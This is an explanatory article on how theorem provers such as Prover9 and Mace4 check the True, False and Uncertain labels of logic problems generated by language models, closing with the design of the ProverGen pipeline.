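# Theorem provers as checkers of reasoning data written by language models

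## What does a theorem prover check?

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that takes statements in a formal language and searches for a proof that another statement follows from them. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades, mostly on problems in algebra and logic. More recently, researchers have used them to check the output of language models. A language model can write thousands of reasoning problems, with answers, for training or testing other models, but the answers are not guaranteed to follow from the text of the problems. A prover can guarantee this for the logical formulas behind a problem. ProverGen, a pipeline that builds its problems around the prover Prover9, was designed for this purpose.

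What a prover checks is quite narrow. Consider a short problem:

> Every baker gets up before five. Some people who get up before five are sleepy by noon. Therefore some bakers are sleepy by noon.

The conclusion does not follow from the two opening statements, though it sounds right and is probably true in most towns. Suppose a village has only two people, Rosa and Tom, who both get up before five. Rosa is a baker and is wide awake at noon. Tom is a postman and is sleepy by noon. Both opening statements are true of this village, but the conclusion is false.

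### Premises, goals and countermodels

The first two statements are the *premises* of the problem, and the statement being checked is the *goal*. Premises *entail* a goal when the goal is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses a prover to check language models' reasoning step by step, writes this as P ⊨ C, meaning that the conclusion C is true in every model of the premises P. In logic, a "model" of a set of statements is a situation in which they are all true, not a language model.

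Rosa and Tom's village is a *countermodel*, a situation in which all the premises are true and the goal is false. One countermodel is enough to show that the premises do not entail the goal. Finding many situations in which the premises and the goal are all true does not prove entailment, because the goal must be true in every situation where the premises are true, including ones that nobody has thought of.

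The premises about bakers do not rule the goal out either. If Rosa were also sleepy by noon, the premises and the goal would both be true. Datasets of reasoning problems commonly label a goal True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Uncertain if they entail neither, as here.

Premises are *consistent* when they can all be true together. Suppose someone adds a third premise, that nobody who gets up before five is sleepy by noon. It contradicts the second, so no situation makes all three true. A countermodel must make all the premises true, so no goal has a countermodel. By the definition of entailment, inconsistent premises therefore entail everything, including that some bakers are sleepy, that no bakers are, and that the moon is a baker. A prover that is working correctly will prove any of these if asked.

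### The notation of first-order logic

Provers of this kind work on formulas of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individuals, their properties and their relations. A *constant* such as rosa names an individual. A *predicate* such as Baker stands for a property or a relation, so Baker(rosa) means "Rosa is a baker". Larger formulas combine these using five connectives and two quantifiers.

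| Symbol | Reading | Example | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∧ | and | Baker(rosa) ∧ Early(rosa) | Rosa is a baker and gets up before five. |
| ∨ | or, possibly both | Baker(tom) ∨ Poet(tom) | Tom is a baker or a poet, or both. |
| ¬ | not | ¬Sleepy(rosa) | Rosa is not sleepy by noon. |
| → | if … then | Early(tom) → Sleepy(tom) | If Tom gets up before five, he is sleepy by noon. |
| ⊕ | exclusive or | Musician(ana) ⊕ Poet(ana) | Ana is a musician or a poet, but not both. |
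| ∀ | for all | ∀x (Baker(x) → Early(x)) | Every baker gets up before five. |
| ∃ | there is | ∃x (Early(x) ∧ Sleepy(x)) | Someone who gets up before five is sleepy by noon. |

Two of these differ from ordinary English. An implication A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so "If Tom gets up before five, he is sleepy by noon" counts as true whenever Tom gets up later. For the same reason, "every baker gets up before five" is true in a village with no bakers. So even if the second premise of the opening problem were strengthened to "everyone who gets up before five is sleepy by noon", the goal would not follow without another premise that there is a baker.

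The names carry no meaning for the program. It would treat Baker exactly as it treats Q17, using only what the premises state about bakers. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) gives an example of the problem this causes. A human reader or a language model can tell from "People like Mark love bbq" that Mark is human, but a prover cannot, because no premise states it.

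### Proof by refutation

A prover cannot inspect every situation, since there are infinitely many. Instead, it adds the negation of the goal to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction. If it succeeds, there is no countermodel (a situation in which the premises and the negated goal are all true), so the premises entail the goal.

Most provers first rewrite everything as *clauses*. The Prover9 Manual's *Glossary* (2009) defines a literal as an atomic formula, such as Baker(rosa), or its negation, and a clause as a set of literals joined by "or". A clause is taken to hold for all values of its variables. To produce clauses, the prover moves negations inward until they apply only to atomic formulas, removes the existential quantifiers, moves the universal ones to the front, and distributes "or" over "and" to get a list of clauses.

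The program removes "there is" by Skolemization, which gives a name to the thing that is supposed to exist. For example, ∃x (Early(x) ∧ Sleepy(x)) becomes the two clauses Early(c) and Sleepy(c), where c is a new constant. When the existential quantifier is inside a universal one, as in "everyone has a mother", the name has to depend on the person, so the program uses a new function f, and the mother of x becomes f(x). The new formula does not mean quite the same as the old one, because it contains a new symbol, but it is inconsistent exactly when the old one is, which is enough for a refutation.

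The prover then applies *resolution*, a rule that John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other containing its negation, drops that pair, and joins what remains into a new clause. For example, resolving ¬Baker(x) ∨ Early(x) with Baker(rosa), with rosa substituted for x, gives Early(rosa). When one clause contains only a literal and the other contains only its negation, the result is the empty clause, which is the contradiction.

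In one example, the premises are that Ana is a musician or a poet but not both, and that she is a poet. The goal is to prove that she is not a musician. M stands for Musician(ana) and P for Poet(ana). The exclusive or M ⊕ P becomes two clauses, one for the condition that at least one of M and P is true and one for the condition that they are not both true.

1. M ∨ P (first premise, "at least one")
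2. ¬M ∨ ¬P (first premise, "not both")
3. P (second premise)
4. M (negation of the goal ¬M)
5. ¬P (from 2 and 4, which clash on M)
6. the empty clause (from 3 and 5)

Assuming that Ana is a musician leads to a contradiction, so the premises entail that she is not. The proof relies on clause 2 ("not both") and doesn't use clause 1. If the formula had ∨ in place of ⊕, clause 2 would be missing. The remaining clauses, M ∨ P, P and M, are all true if Ana is both a musician and a poet, so the goal would no longer follow and the correct label would change.

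With only two atomic statements, a cruder check is to try every combination of truth values. M and P have four combinations, and only one, M false and P true, satisfies both premises. The goal is true in that combination, so it follows from the premises. With n atomic statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, and once quantifiers range over a domain of unknown size, there is no limit to the number of cases.

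The same method fails to prove the conclusion about the bakers. The premises give the clauses ¬Baker(x) ∨ Early(x), Early(c) and Sleepy(c), and the negated goal gives ¬Baker(x) ∨ ¬Sleepy(x). Resolving the negated goal with Sleepy(c) gives ¬Baker(c). No further resolution is possible because no clause states that anyone is a baker, so the search ends without a contradiction. The remaining clauses outline a countermodel in which c, like Tom, gets up early, is sleepy by noon and is not a baker.

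### Prover9 and its companion Mace4

William McCune, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, released Prover9 in 2005. In the abstract of his conference talk *Release of Prover9* (2005), he described it as a prover for first-order and equational logic with a fully automatic mode.

Before Prover9, McCune, who died in 2011, wrote the provers Otter, which Prover9 succeeded, and EQP, which solved the Robbins problem, then an open question in algebra. The memorial volume *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)* (2013) counts him among the founders of practical theorem proving and model building. In March 2026 Jeffrey Machado and Larry Lesyna released a substantial revision of Prover9 that still accepts the old input files, and the Prover9 home page recommends it to all users.

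The input is a plain text file with the premises in one list and the goal in another. Ana's problem looks like this:

```
formulas(assumptions).
  (Musician(ana) | Poet(ana)) & -(Musician(ana) & Poet(ana)).
  Poet(ana).
end_of_list.

formulas(goals).
  -Musician(ana).
end_of_list.
```

In the file, `-` stands for ¬, `&` for ∧, `|` for ∨ and `->` for →, and the words `all` and `exists` stand for the quantifiers. The file writes out the exclusive or in full because the list of connectives in the Prover9 Manual's *Clauses and Formulas* (2009) doesn't include one, although Lam and colleagues say Prover9 has a built-in function for it. According to the same chapter, Prover9 by default reads an unquantified name as a variable if it begins with a lower-case letter from u to z. Poet(ana) is therefore a statement about Ana, but Poet(william) means that everything is a poet, which can cause errors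 in automatically generated files.

Prover9 always works by refutation. According to the Prover9 Manual's *Goals and Denials* (2009), the goals list is a convenience for the user, since the program negates the goal, turns it into clauses and adds them to the other clauses before the search begins.

The Prover9 Manual's *The Inference Loop* (2009) describes the search as a loop over two lists. The "sos" list (for "set of support") holds clauses that have not yet been picked, and the "usable" list holds those that have already been picked. At each round Prover9 picks a clause from the sos list, favouring a mixture of old clauses and short ones, and moves it to the usable list. It then draws every inference it can between that clause and the usable ones, simplifies the results, discards the redundant ones and adds the rest to the sos list. In Ana's problem, M ∨ P is redundant from the start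 because the premise P is stronger.

If the loop reaches a contradiction, Prover9 prints the proof. Each line has a number and a justification that cites earlier lines by number, so a person or another program can trace the contradiction back to the premises behind it.

A run can also end without a proof, and the program that called Prover9 can tell the cases apart by a numerical exit code, which the Prover9 Manual's *Running Prover9* (2009) lists:

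- Code 0: Prover9 found the proof.
- Code 2: the waiting list is empty and there is nothing left to infer.
- Codes 3 to 6: the run hit a limit on memory, on time, or on the number of clauses.
- Codes 1 and 102: a fatal error, often a mistake in the user's syntax, or a crash.

Only the first settles the question by itself. A run that hits its time limit leaves the question open, since the prover might have found a proof a second later. A syntax error gives no information about the problem, and a pipeline that recorded every code other than 0 as "does not follow" would assign that label because of typing mistakes.

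Code 2 is harder to interpret. For the bakers, an empty waiting list means that the premises do not entail the goal, but this does not hold in general. According to the Prover9 Manual's *Automatic Modes* (2009), the default mode limits the weight of a clause, roughly its length, to 100 and the waiting list to 10,000 clauses. As the list fills up, Prover9 applies stricter criteria for keeping clauses and may discard one that a proof needs. McCune intended the main inference rules to be complete, but the Prover9 Manual's *Inference Rules* (2009) warns users not to rely on this because it has not been rigorously analysed. The entry for the 2009 version in Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, states that "termination does not indicate satisfiability". Small puzzles stay far below these limits, so the risk for them is slight. Still, an empty list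 is weaker evidence than a countermodel, which anyone can check by going through the premises.

Mace4 is a *model finder*, a program that searches for a situation satisfying given formulas, and it is used here to look for countermodels. It accepts nearly the same input files as Prover9. The Prover9 Manual's *Mace4 (Models And CounterExamples)* (2009) suggests running the two side by side, with Prover9 looking for a proof and Mace4 for a counterexample. Mace4 starts with a domain of two individuals and tries to fill in tables that state which individuals have which properties. If it fails, it tries three individuals, then four, and so on. In the bakers example it can stop at two, the number of people in Rosa and Tom's village.

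Mace4 and Prover9 interpret numerals differently. Mace4 treats 0, 1 and 2 as distinct individuals, while Prover9 treats them as ordinary names, and two names may refer to the same individual. The formula 0 = 1 is therefore always false in Mace4 but can be true in Prover9, according to the Prover9 Manual (2009). If a dataset named its characters with numbers, the countermodel check and the proof check could be run on slightly different problems.

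Prover9 is far less powerful than current provers such as Vampire and E. Its 2009 version is entered every year in Sutcliffe's competition for theorem provers as a fixed point for measuring progress, and it is expected to fall further behind each time. This hardly matters for short puzzles, and Prover9's notation has the advantage of being close to textbook logic. Lam and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to translate problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. Prover9 could run 84% of the translations, compared with 40% for the solver Z3. On simpler problems, however, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Command R+ did better with Z3.

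### Soundness, completeness and searches that never end

A proof procedure is *sound* if it proves only what the premises entail. It is *complete* if, with enough time and memory, it can prove everything they entail. First-order logic has procedures with both properties, such as resolution combined with a rule for merging duplicate literals.

A prover can also be unsound because its code has bugs. Sutcliffe's competition requires every entrant to be sound, and tests this by giving the provers statements that do not follow. A system that "proves" one of them has to be repaired or withdrawn. The rules do not require provers to be complete. It makes sense to put soundness first when checking data too, because an unsound prover certifies wrong items, while an incomplete one only lowers the yield by missing some correct ones.

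In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order premises and every goal, whether the premises entail the goal. A complete search will eventually find a proof if the premises entail the goal. If they do not, the search may run forever, and no general method can determine whether a search that is still running will ever finish. Logicians therefore call entailment in first-order logic *semi-decidable*.

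In one example, the premises are that everyone is shorter than someone, and that if one person is shorter than a second who is shorter than a third, the first is shorter than the third. The goal is that someone is shorter than themselves. In any finite group that satisfies the premises, the goal is true, because a chain of ever taller people must eventually return to someone already in it. In an endless line of people, each taller than the last, the premises are true and the goal is false, so the premises do not entail the goal. Mace4 cannot show this because it searches only finite domains. Plain resolution cannot show it either, because it generates a taller person f(x) for each x, then f(f(x)), then f(f(f(x))), and never stops.

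Puzzles about a few named people and some simple rules mostly avoid this trouble. Skolemization adds only constants if no "there is" falls inside a "for all" after the negated goal is added to the premises. If the puzzle also has no functions of its own, there are finitely many individuals to consider, and a suitable procedure always reaches an answer. The bakers' problem meets these conditions. Problems with richer sentences, such as "every student admires some teacher", can lose this guarantee.

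### Three uses of the word "sound"

Philosophers also call arguments "sound", but in a different sense. An argument is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. "Every planet is a star; Mars is a planet; therefore Mars is a star" is valid but unsound. A sound prover will still prove it, because the prover does not check whether statements are true in the real world.

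A data item has *logical soundness* when its stored label and any stored reasoning steps match what the item's formulas entail. The argument about Mars with the label True is logically sound even though it has a false premise. The argument about bakers with the label True is not logically sound, even if a survey found that every premise was correct and that half the bakers in the country were asleep by lunchtime.

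## What do True, False and Uncertain mean, and how is each established?

To choose between True, False and Uncertain, a pipeline has to use the prover to check both whether the premises entail the goal and whether they entail its negation. The first check alone cannot distinguish False from Uncertain. The premises about the bakers do not entail that some bakers are sleepy by noon, but they would also fail to entail it if they ruled out sleepy bakers altogether, and then the right label would be False.

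Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers, but the labels cover only three. The table lists all four with the matching terms from TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, a standard vocabulary for reporting theorem provers' results.

| Do the premises entail the goal? | Do they entail its negation? | The goal in situations where all the premises are true | Label | TPTP's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
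| yes | no | always true | True | SatisfiableAxiomsTheorem |
| no | yes | always false | False | SatisfiableAxiomsCounterTheorem |
| no | no | true in some, false in others | Uncertain | NoConsequence |
| yes | yes | there are no such situations | none | ContradictoryAxioms |

Some datasets write Unknown for Uncertain, and the label is supposed to be used only when it is established that neither the goal nor its negation follows. In TPTP's vocabulary, "Unknown" means that nobody has yet established the status of the problem.

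A prover can test whether the premises entail a goal or its negation by looking for contradictions. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, used the prover Vampire in this way to audit FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems. They first checked that the premises were consistent. The label then had to be True if the premises contradicted the negated goal, False if they contradicted the goal, and Uncertain if they contradicted neither. Of the 1,001 training problems, 674 passed with their original formulas and another 23 passed after language models repaired the formulas. Ni and colleagues left the other 304 for human review because they still had inconsistent premises or a result that disagreed with the label. Most of these failures seem to come from faulty formulas, since the paper puts the share of possible label errors at only 3.8%.

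Negating a goal swaps True and False and leaves Uncertain unchanged. If "Ana is a musician" is False, "Ana is not a musician" is True. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use this rule to check language models, which often answer Unknown when the premises prove or disprove the goal. They ask a model about a goal and its negation, and look for pairs of answers that break the rule. They point out that the rule holds only for consistent premises.

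### When both answers are yes

In the last row of the table, the premises are inconsistent, so they entail both the goal and its negation. For example, the two premises about the bakers become inconsistent when we add the third, that nobody who gets up before five is sleepy by noon. A pipeline that stops at the first proof it finds will then label "some bakers are sleepy by noon" True if it tries to prove the goal first, and False if it tries to prove the negation first. Many provers would report just "Theorem" in either case, because that term in TPTP's vocabulary also covers inconsistent premises.

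Some systems answer Uncertain or Unknown when they reach conflicting conclusions. For the hardest questions, the method of Huang and colleagues ends with two yes-or-no queries to the language model, and it returns Unknown if the model answers yes to both. A prompt for FOLIO in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) tells the model to answer Uncertain if its reasoning leads to conflicting conclusions. This is a sensible fallback for an unreliable reasoner, because one of the two conclusions is probably a mistake. But Uncertain is the wrong label for a data item whose premises really do conflict, because it means that the premises entail neither a statement nor its negation, and conflicting premises entail both. Such an item needs to be repaired or deleted.

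The direct test for inconsistency is to give the premises alone to a model finder such as Mace4. If it finds a situation in which they are all true, they are consistent. The premises are also shown to be inconsistent if no line of Prover9's printed proof depends on the negated goal. A proof that does use the negated goal is only weak evidence that the premises are consistent, since a prover may well find one even when they are not.

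### Why Uncertain is not a third truth value

Papers on these datasets often call the labels truth values. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) calls Unknown a "third truth value", and *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ProverGen, describes Prover9 as calculating the "truth values" of facts. The term is harmless as shorthand, but labels differ from truth values in that the labels of a compound statement's parts don't always determine the label of the whole.

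Suppose the only premise is that Ann is a poet or a musician, where "or" allows both. Three kinds of situation fit the premise:

| Situation | Poet | Musician | Poet or musician | Poet or not poet | Poet and musician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is only a poet | true | false | true | true | false |
| Ann is only a musician | false | true | true | true | false |
| Ann is both | true | true | true | true | true |
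| **Label** | **Uncertain** | **Uncertain** | **True** | **True** | **Uncertain** |

Within each situation every statement is simply true or false. Uncertain appears only in the bottom row, which summarises the column above it.

The labels are not *truth-functional*, which means that the labels of a statement's parts do not always determine the label of the whole. "Ann is a poet or a musician" and "Ann is a poet or a poet" each join two Uncertain statements with "or". The first is True because it is the premise, but the second is Uncertain because it means only that Ann is a poet. The same happens with "and". "Ann is a poet and a musician" is Uncertain, while "Ann is a poet and not a poet" is False, though all four parts are Uncertain.

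Some logics have a genuine third value, and the best known uses the "strong" tables that the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. In these tables, "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise has the third value. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise has the third value. The negation of a statement with the third value also has the third value. The tables suit the computations Kleene had in mind, which might never return an answer. In Ann's case, they give the third value to the premise itself, "Ann is a poet or a musician", and to "Ann is a poet or not a poet", which is true in every situation.

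If the parts of a compound goal have the right labels, a program that labelled the goal by Kleene's tables would never write a wrong True or False. The tables return True or False only when the result would be the same whether the Uncertain parts were true or false, so the premises entail that result. But the program would label some goals Uncertain even though the premises prove or disprove them.

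It would make no errors on many ordinary problems. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes a story in which everyone who is good at time management has more chances of promotion. James, whom the paper treats as one of the employees, does not have more chances, so he is not good at time management. The story does not settle whether he exercises every week, but the goal "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is False because its second half is False. Kleene's table for "and" gives the same answer.

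A closer relative of the Uncertain label is *supervaluation*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1966 for statements that lack a truth value. A statement is "supertrue" if it is true under every acceptable way of filling the gaps. The table about Ann works the same way, with the three situations as the ways of filling the gaps, so "Ann is a poet or not a poet" comes out true although neither half does. But philosophers mostly apply supervaluation to cases where there may be no fact of the matter, such as whether a man of middling height is tall, whereas Ann either is a poet or isn't, and the premise does not determine which.

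A label depends on the whole list of premises, so adding a premise can change it from Uncertain to True or False. True and False labels don't change as long as the premises stay consistent. A new premise can only rule out situations, so a goal that was true in all of them, or false in all of them, stays that way in those that remain.

This matters for distractions, which are premises that a pipeline adds to a problem but that aren't needed to settle the goal. Qi and colleagues give an example in which d₁ is True, d₂ is Uncertain, and the added rule is (d₁ ⊕ d₂) → f₁, where f₁ is a fact in the main line of reasoning. The rule does not help to establish f₁, because its condition is Uncertain. But if the rest of the problem makes f₁ False, d₁ ⊕ d₂ must also be false, so d₁ and d₂ have the same truth value. Since d₁ is True, d₂ is now True as well. If the rest of the problem makes f₁ True instead,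 d₂ stays Uncertain. A pipeline that stores the label Uncertain should therefore put the two questions to the prover after it has assembled the complete list of premises.

### Open and closed worlds

Everything so far relies on the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement may be true or false if the premises do not settle it. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any fact that has no proof counts as false. People often read lists this way. If a railway timetable shows no train at 4:15, passengers conclude that there is none, even though nothing in the timetable explicitly rules one out. The matching rule of inference is *negation as failure*, which *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (2021) defines as concluding "not S" when all possible proofs of S fail.

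Tafjord and colleagues built closed-world and open-world versions of ProofWriter's puzzles, each with five main sets of about 100,000 questions. The puzzles consist of simple facts and if-then rules in English. In the closed-world version, every answer is True or False. In the open-world version, the answer can also be Unknown, and the facts and the conclusions of rules may be negative, which would be redundant in a closed world. When the facts and rules prove neither a statement nor its negation, the open-world answer is Unknown, while the closed-world answer is False for a positive statement such as "Erin is kind" and True for a negative one such as "Erin is not kind".

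Closing the world does more than turn Unknown into False. One of ProofWriter's examples includes the fact that Erin is young and these rules:

- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

In an open world, "Erin is quiet" is Unknown because she might be kind, in which case the first rule would not apply to her. In a closed world, nothing proves that Erin is blue, so nothing proves that she is kind, and she counts as not kind. She is therefore big, which makes her quiet, and the answer is True. Adding the fact that Erin is blue makes her kind, so the first rule no longer applies and the answer changes to False. Under entailment, adding a fact can never change an answer from True to False.

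The closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it cannot be proved, does not work for every set of premises. The premise that Ann is a poet or a musician proves neither that she is a poet nor that she is a musician. The assumption would make both statements false, which contradicts the premise. A pipeline that labeled everything it could not prove "False" would therefore turn a consistent premise into an inconsistent set of statements.

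ProofWriter avoids the problem by allowing only single statements as facts and a single conclusion in each rule, so a puzzle cannot state "Ann is a poet or a musician" as a fact. It can include the rule "if Ann is not a poet, she is a musician", which is equivalent in first-order logic. Under negation as failure, this rule makes Ann a musician and not a poet. The rule "if Ann is not a musician, she is a poet" is also equivalent, but it makes her a poet and not a musician. A puzzle with both rules would support both answers equally. Datalog, the rule language that ProofWriter follows, therefore requires theories to be *stratified*, meaning that no fact may depend on its own negation through a chain of rules. The earlier dataset, RuleTaker, contained a few puzzles that were not stratified because of a bug in the program that checked for this, so Tafjord and colleagues generated the theories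 afresh when they revised it.

Even ProofWriter's open-world labels do not always match entailment. An example in the appendix has twenty sentences, among them "The lion is not big" and "If something chases the lion then it is big". These two entail that the lion does not chase itself, but that is missing from the nine implications that Tafjord and colleagues list as the full set for this puzzle. Under their definition, a fact is true only if the puzzle states it or it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true, so they never infer that a rule's condition is false because its conclusion is false. "The lion chases the lion" would therefore be Unknown in ProofWriter, while Prover9 would prove it False. Anyone who mixes ProofWriter's open-world questions with data labelled by a first-order prover should run the prover on both, or the same problem could appear in the training set with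 two different answers.

### What counts as evidence for each label

A proof establishes entailment, but non-entailment needs evidence of another kind. For each row of the table of outcomes there is something a pipeline could store that would establish the result:

- **True:** a proof of the goal, and one situation in which all the premises are true.
- **False:** a proof of the negated goal, and one situation in which all the premises are true.
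- **Uncertain:** one situation in which the premises and the goal are all true, and another in which the premises are true and the goal is false.
- **Inconsistent premises:** a proof of a contradiction from the premises alone.

The situation in the first two entries only shows that the premises are consistent, so a pipeline can check consistency once and reuse the situation for every goal attached to the same premises. For Uncertain, both situations are necessary because each is a countermodel to one of the two possible entailments. They also show that the premises are consistent. In Ann's case, a village where she is only a poet and another where she is only a musician are enough to show that "Ann is a poet" is Uncertain.

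A program that can only find or check proofs can certify True and False, but not Uncertain. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a language model for proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. It gives no such reward for the model's argument that an answer is Unknown, which has no formal statement to prove.

The other way to establish Uncertain is to exhaust the search, as in the bakers' problem, where the inferences ran out before any contradiction appeared. The pipeline also has to exhaust a second search, with the goal itself in place of its negation. Neither search counts as evidence if the prover discarded clauses that a proof might have needed. According to DHBW Stuttgart's *E REMARKS.english*, the prover E prints "No proof found!" when the formulas are satisfiable, and "Out of unprocessed clauses!" when it has no clauses left to process but its settings may have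 discarded useful ones. Prover9 uses one exit code for both cases. Setting its `sos_limit` parameter to −1 removes one cause of the ambiguity by lifting the limit on the waiting list, according to Prover9's manual, but the user also has to check the limit on clause weight.

A timeout does not establish True, False or Uncertain. TPTP classifies it as "no success", together with crashes and runs that have not started. A program can easily mislabel a problem as Uncertain when the prover times out on both questions, because a problem that really is Uncertain also yields no proof either time. NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for working with language, includes a wrapper for calling Prover9. According to a comment in NLTK's *Interface to the Prover9 Theorem Prover*, if Prover9 finds no proof within the time limit, 60 seconds by default, it "will return false". NLTK's documentation shows that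 the same module also defines a special error for exceeded limits, so anyone who builds on it should test which of the two happens.

*Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Temporal Order based on Japanese CCG* (2022) describes a system that answers "yes" if Vampire proves a hypothesis, "no" if Vampire proves its negation, and "unknown" if it proves neither, with a limit of 300 seconds. The paper describes no separate answer for timeouts, so a hypothesis whose proof takes 301 seconds would apparently be labelled "unknown". Negated hypotheses were especially slow to prove because the added negation made the formula more complex. The remedy was to swap the Japanese words for "before" and "from then on" in the hypothesis, which reverses its meaning without lengthening the formula. Without such a remedy, a system of this kind would wrongly answer "unknown" more often when the correct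 answer is "no" than when it is "yes".

Labeling timeouts as Uncertain harms training data more than the same number of random errors would. Provers time out on the problems with the longest and most intricate proofs, so this mislabels the hardest True and False items. A model trained on them may learn that the answer to a long, complicated problem is probably Uncertain.

Solver failures are easy to record separately from Uncertain. The solver in *LINC* (2023), a system in which a language model translates a problem into logic and Prover9 solves it, returns one of the three labels or raises an exception if the formulas have faulty syntax. When Ni and colleagues test a reasoning system, their program records timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers under separate headings. Their own test system, which uses Z3, assigns Uncertain whenever neither query comes back as unsatisfiable. But Z3 can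 also reply "unknown" when it cannot decide, so two such replies would make the problem Uncertain even though Z3 had decided neither query. For a generated dataset, the simplest policy is to discard every item on which a run hit a limit, since the generator can make another.

The same difficulty affects False in a closed world, where a fact counts as false because it has no proof. To establish a False label, a program must show that every attempt at a proof fails. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) notes that such checks are undecidable in full first-order logic, as is entailment. Tafjord and colleagues could do these checks because their puzzles are small enough for a program to list every proof, even though some questions have more than 3,000 proofs.

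### Why small puzzles can be settled

Since no algorithm decides entailment for every first-order problem, no pipeline is guaranteed to find the right label for every problem it might generate. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) proves a version of this limit for systems in which one program proposes proofs and another checks them. A better proposer finds more of the existing proofs within a given budget, but no order of proposals and no budget lets the system recognise every statement that has no proof. The guarantee is possible only for restricted classes of problems that are decidable, and many puzzles in reasoning datasets belong to one.

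The bakers' problem uses three predicates, Baker, Early and Sleepy. Each is a one-place predicate, meaning that it describes a single individual, unlike a relation such as "taller than". A person either has or lacks each property, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of person. If a village has forty bakers who get up early and are not sleepy, removing thirty-nine of them does not change whether any statement built from the three predicates, the connectives and the quantifiers is true. The same applies to a village with infinitely many people. So if there is a countermodel, there is one with at most eight people.

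This turns the search into a finite count. Up to duplicates, a village is determined by which of the eight kinds live there, and since it needs at least one inhabitant, there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 villages to check. The first premise, that every baker gets up before five, rules out the two kinds of baker who do not. The second requires at least one early riser who is sleepy by noon. Of the 255 villages, 48 satisfy both premises. Some baker is sleepy by noon in 32 of them and none is in the other 16, so the goal is Uncertain. (The two-to-one majority has no bearing on the label. A single village on each side would do.)

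With k one-place predicates and no equality sign, the program never needs a situation with more than 2ᵏ individuals. Names do not raise this limit, because without equality nothing prevents two names from referring to the same individual. The program only has to try each name with each kind of person. The German mathematician Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that this part of logic is decidable. The argument for the limit fails with equality, because a premise can then state that there are at least three poets, and merging them can make that premise false. One-place problems with equality are still decidable but may need larger situations.

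A decidable problem can still be slow to solve. With ten predicates there are 1,024 kinds of person and about 10³⁰⁸ villages, too many to list. Provers and model finders take shortcuts that usually make such problems easy, and the theorem guarantees that a finite search can find an answer.

ProverGen's published examples are mostly about the attributes of one named individual, such as whether Sawyer is a poet or has good dance skills, and they fall within this class. A single two-place relation is enough to take a problem outside it, as with the endless line of ever taller people, where the only countermodels are infinite. FOLIO also goes outside it by using equality and relations such as "is located in". Han and colleagues state that they set up FOLIO's premises and conclusions so that their inference engine always returns an answer, given enough time and memory. That assurance doesn't extend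 to a pipeline that generates new problems with relations, so the pipeline needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when a run reaches it.

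## How does ProverGen build a problem around a prover?

ProverGen generates short reasoning problems, mostly about a single person or pet, and stores each one with its formulas, its label and the steps that lead to the label. Qi and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, together with ProverQA, a dataset of 1,500 problems generated with it. A language model writes all the English in these problems, and Prover9 checks the logic.

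### What the existing datasets lacked

Most large datasets of first-order problems come from templates. For a rule of the form A → B, a program might use the template "Every A is B" and fill in words at random. It can generate any number of problems this way. ProofWriter (Ai2, 2020) has 500,000 questions with answers and proofs. But the sentences all sound alike, and the rules are simple.

People write more natural English and use more complicated rules, but they are slow. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues collected 1,430 conclusions for FOLIO, based on only 487 sets of premises. Qi and colleagues add that FOLIO's annotators made typing and reasoning mistakes and recorded no reasoning steps. They also point out that a hand-written dataset is hard to replace once its questions have leaked into the training data of the models under test. Finally, they note that because FOLIO takes its material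 from Wikipedia, a model may answer correctly from facts it learned in training instead of deriving the conclusion from the premises.

ProverGen uses a language model to word its problems and Prover9 to label them. The model can write varied English quickly, but it makes too many mistakes in long chains of reasoning for its labels to be reliable.

Qi and colleagues say a good dataset should be easy to enlarge, use natural and varied English, include formulas that a prover can check, and come with reasoning steps. In their own comparison of seven datasets, only ProverQA meets all four requirements. ProofWriter falls short on language and formulas, and FOLIO falls short on size and reasoning steps.

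### A name, a keyword and a story

For each problem, the pipeline draws a name from public lists of baby names and pet names, and a keyword from WordNet, a database of English words. In the paper's main example, the name is Sawyer and the keyword is "elegant". Without a keyword, models tend to write much the same story every time. The pipeline then asks a language model for a story of at most 150 words that fits the name and keyword, and for a category such as "human" or "cat". The prompt includes finished examples. For ProverQA, Qi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

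The story provides a setting from which the model later picks predicates such as "is a performer". It does not influence the logic or appear in the question that a solver reads. According to the instructions that Qi and colleagues published with their code, the script that builds the logic skeleton runs first. Its settings include no name, keyword or language model.

### Growing the skeleton from the goal down

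The logic skeleton is a tree of formulas with the goal at the root. ProverGen builds it from the top down. It fixes the goal and its label, looks for premises that would give the goal that label, and then treats each of those premises as a new goal. Many other generators work from the bottom up, starting with premises and looking for something that follows. Qi and colleagues argue that this often produces unrelated premises, and give the example of Sawyer, who is a poet, comes from Mars and is a large, fluffy cat.

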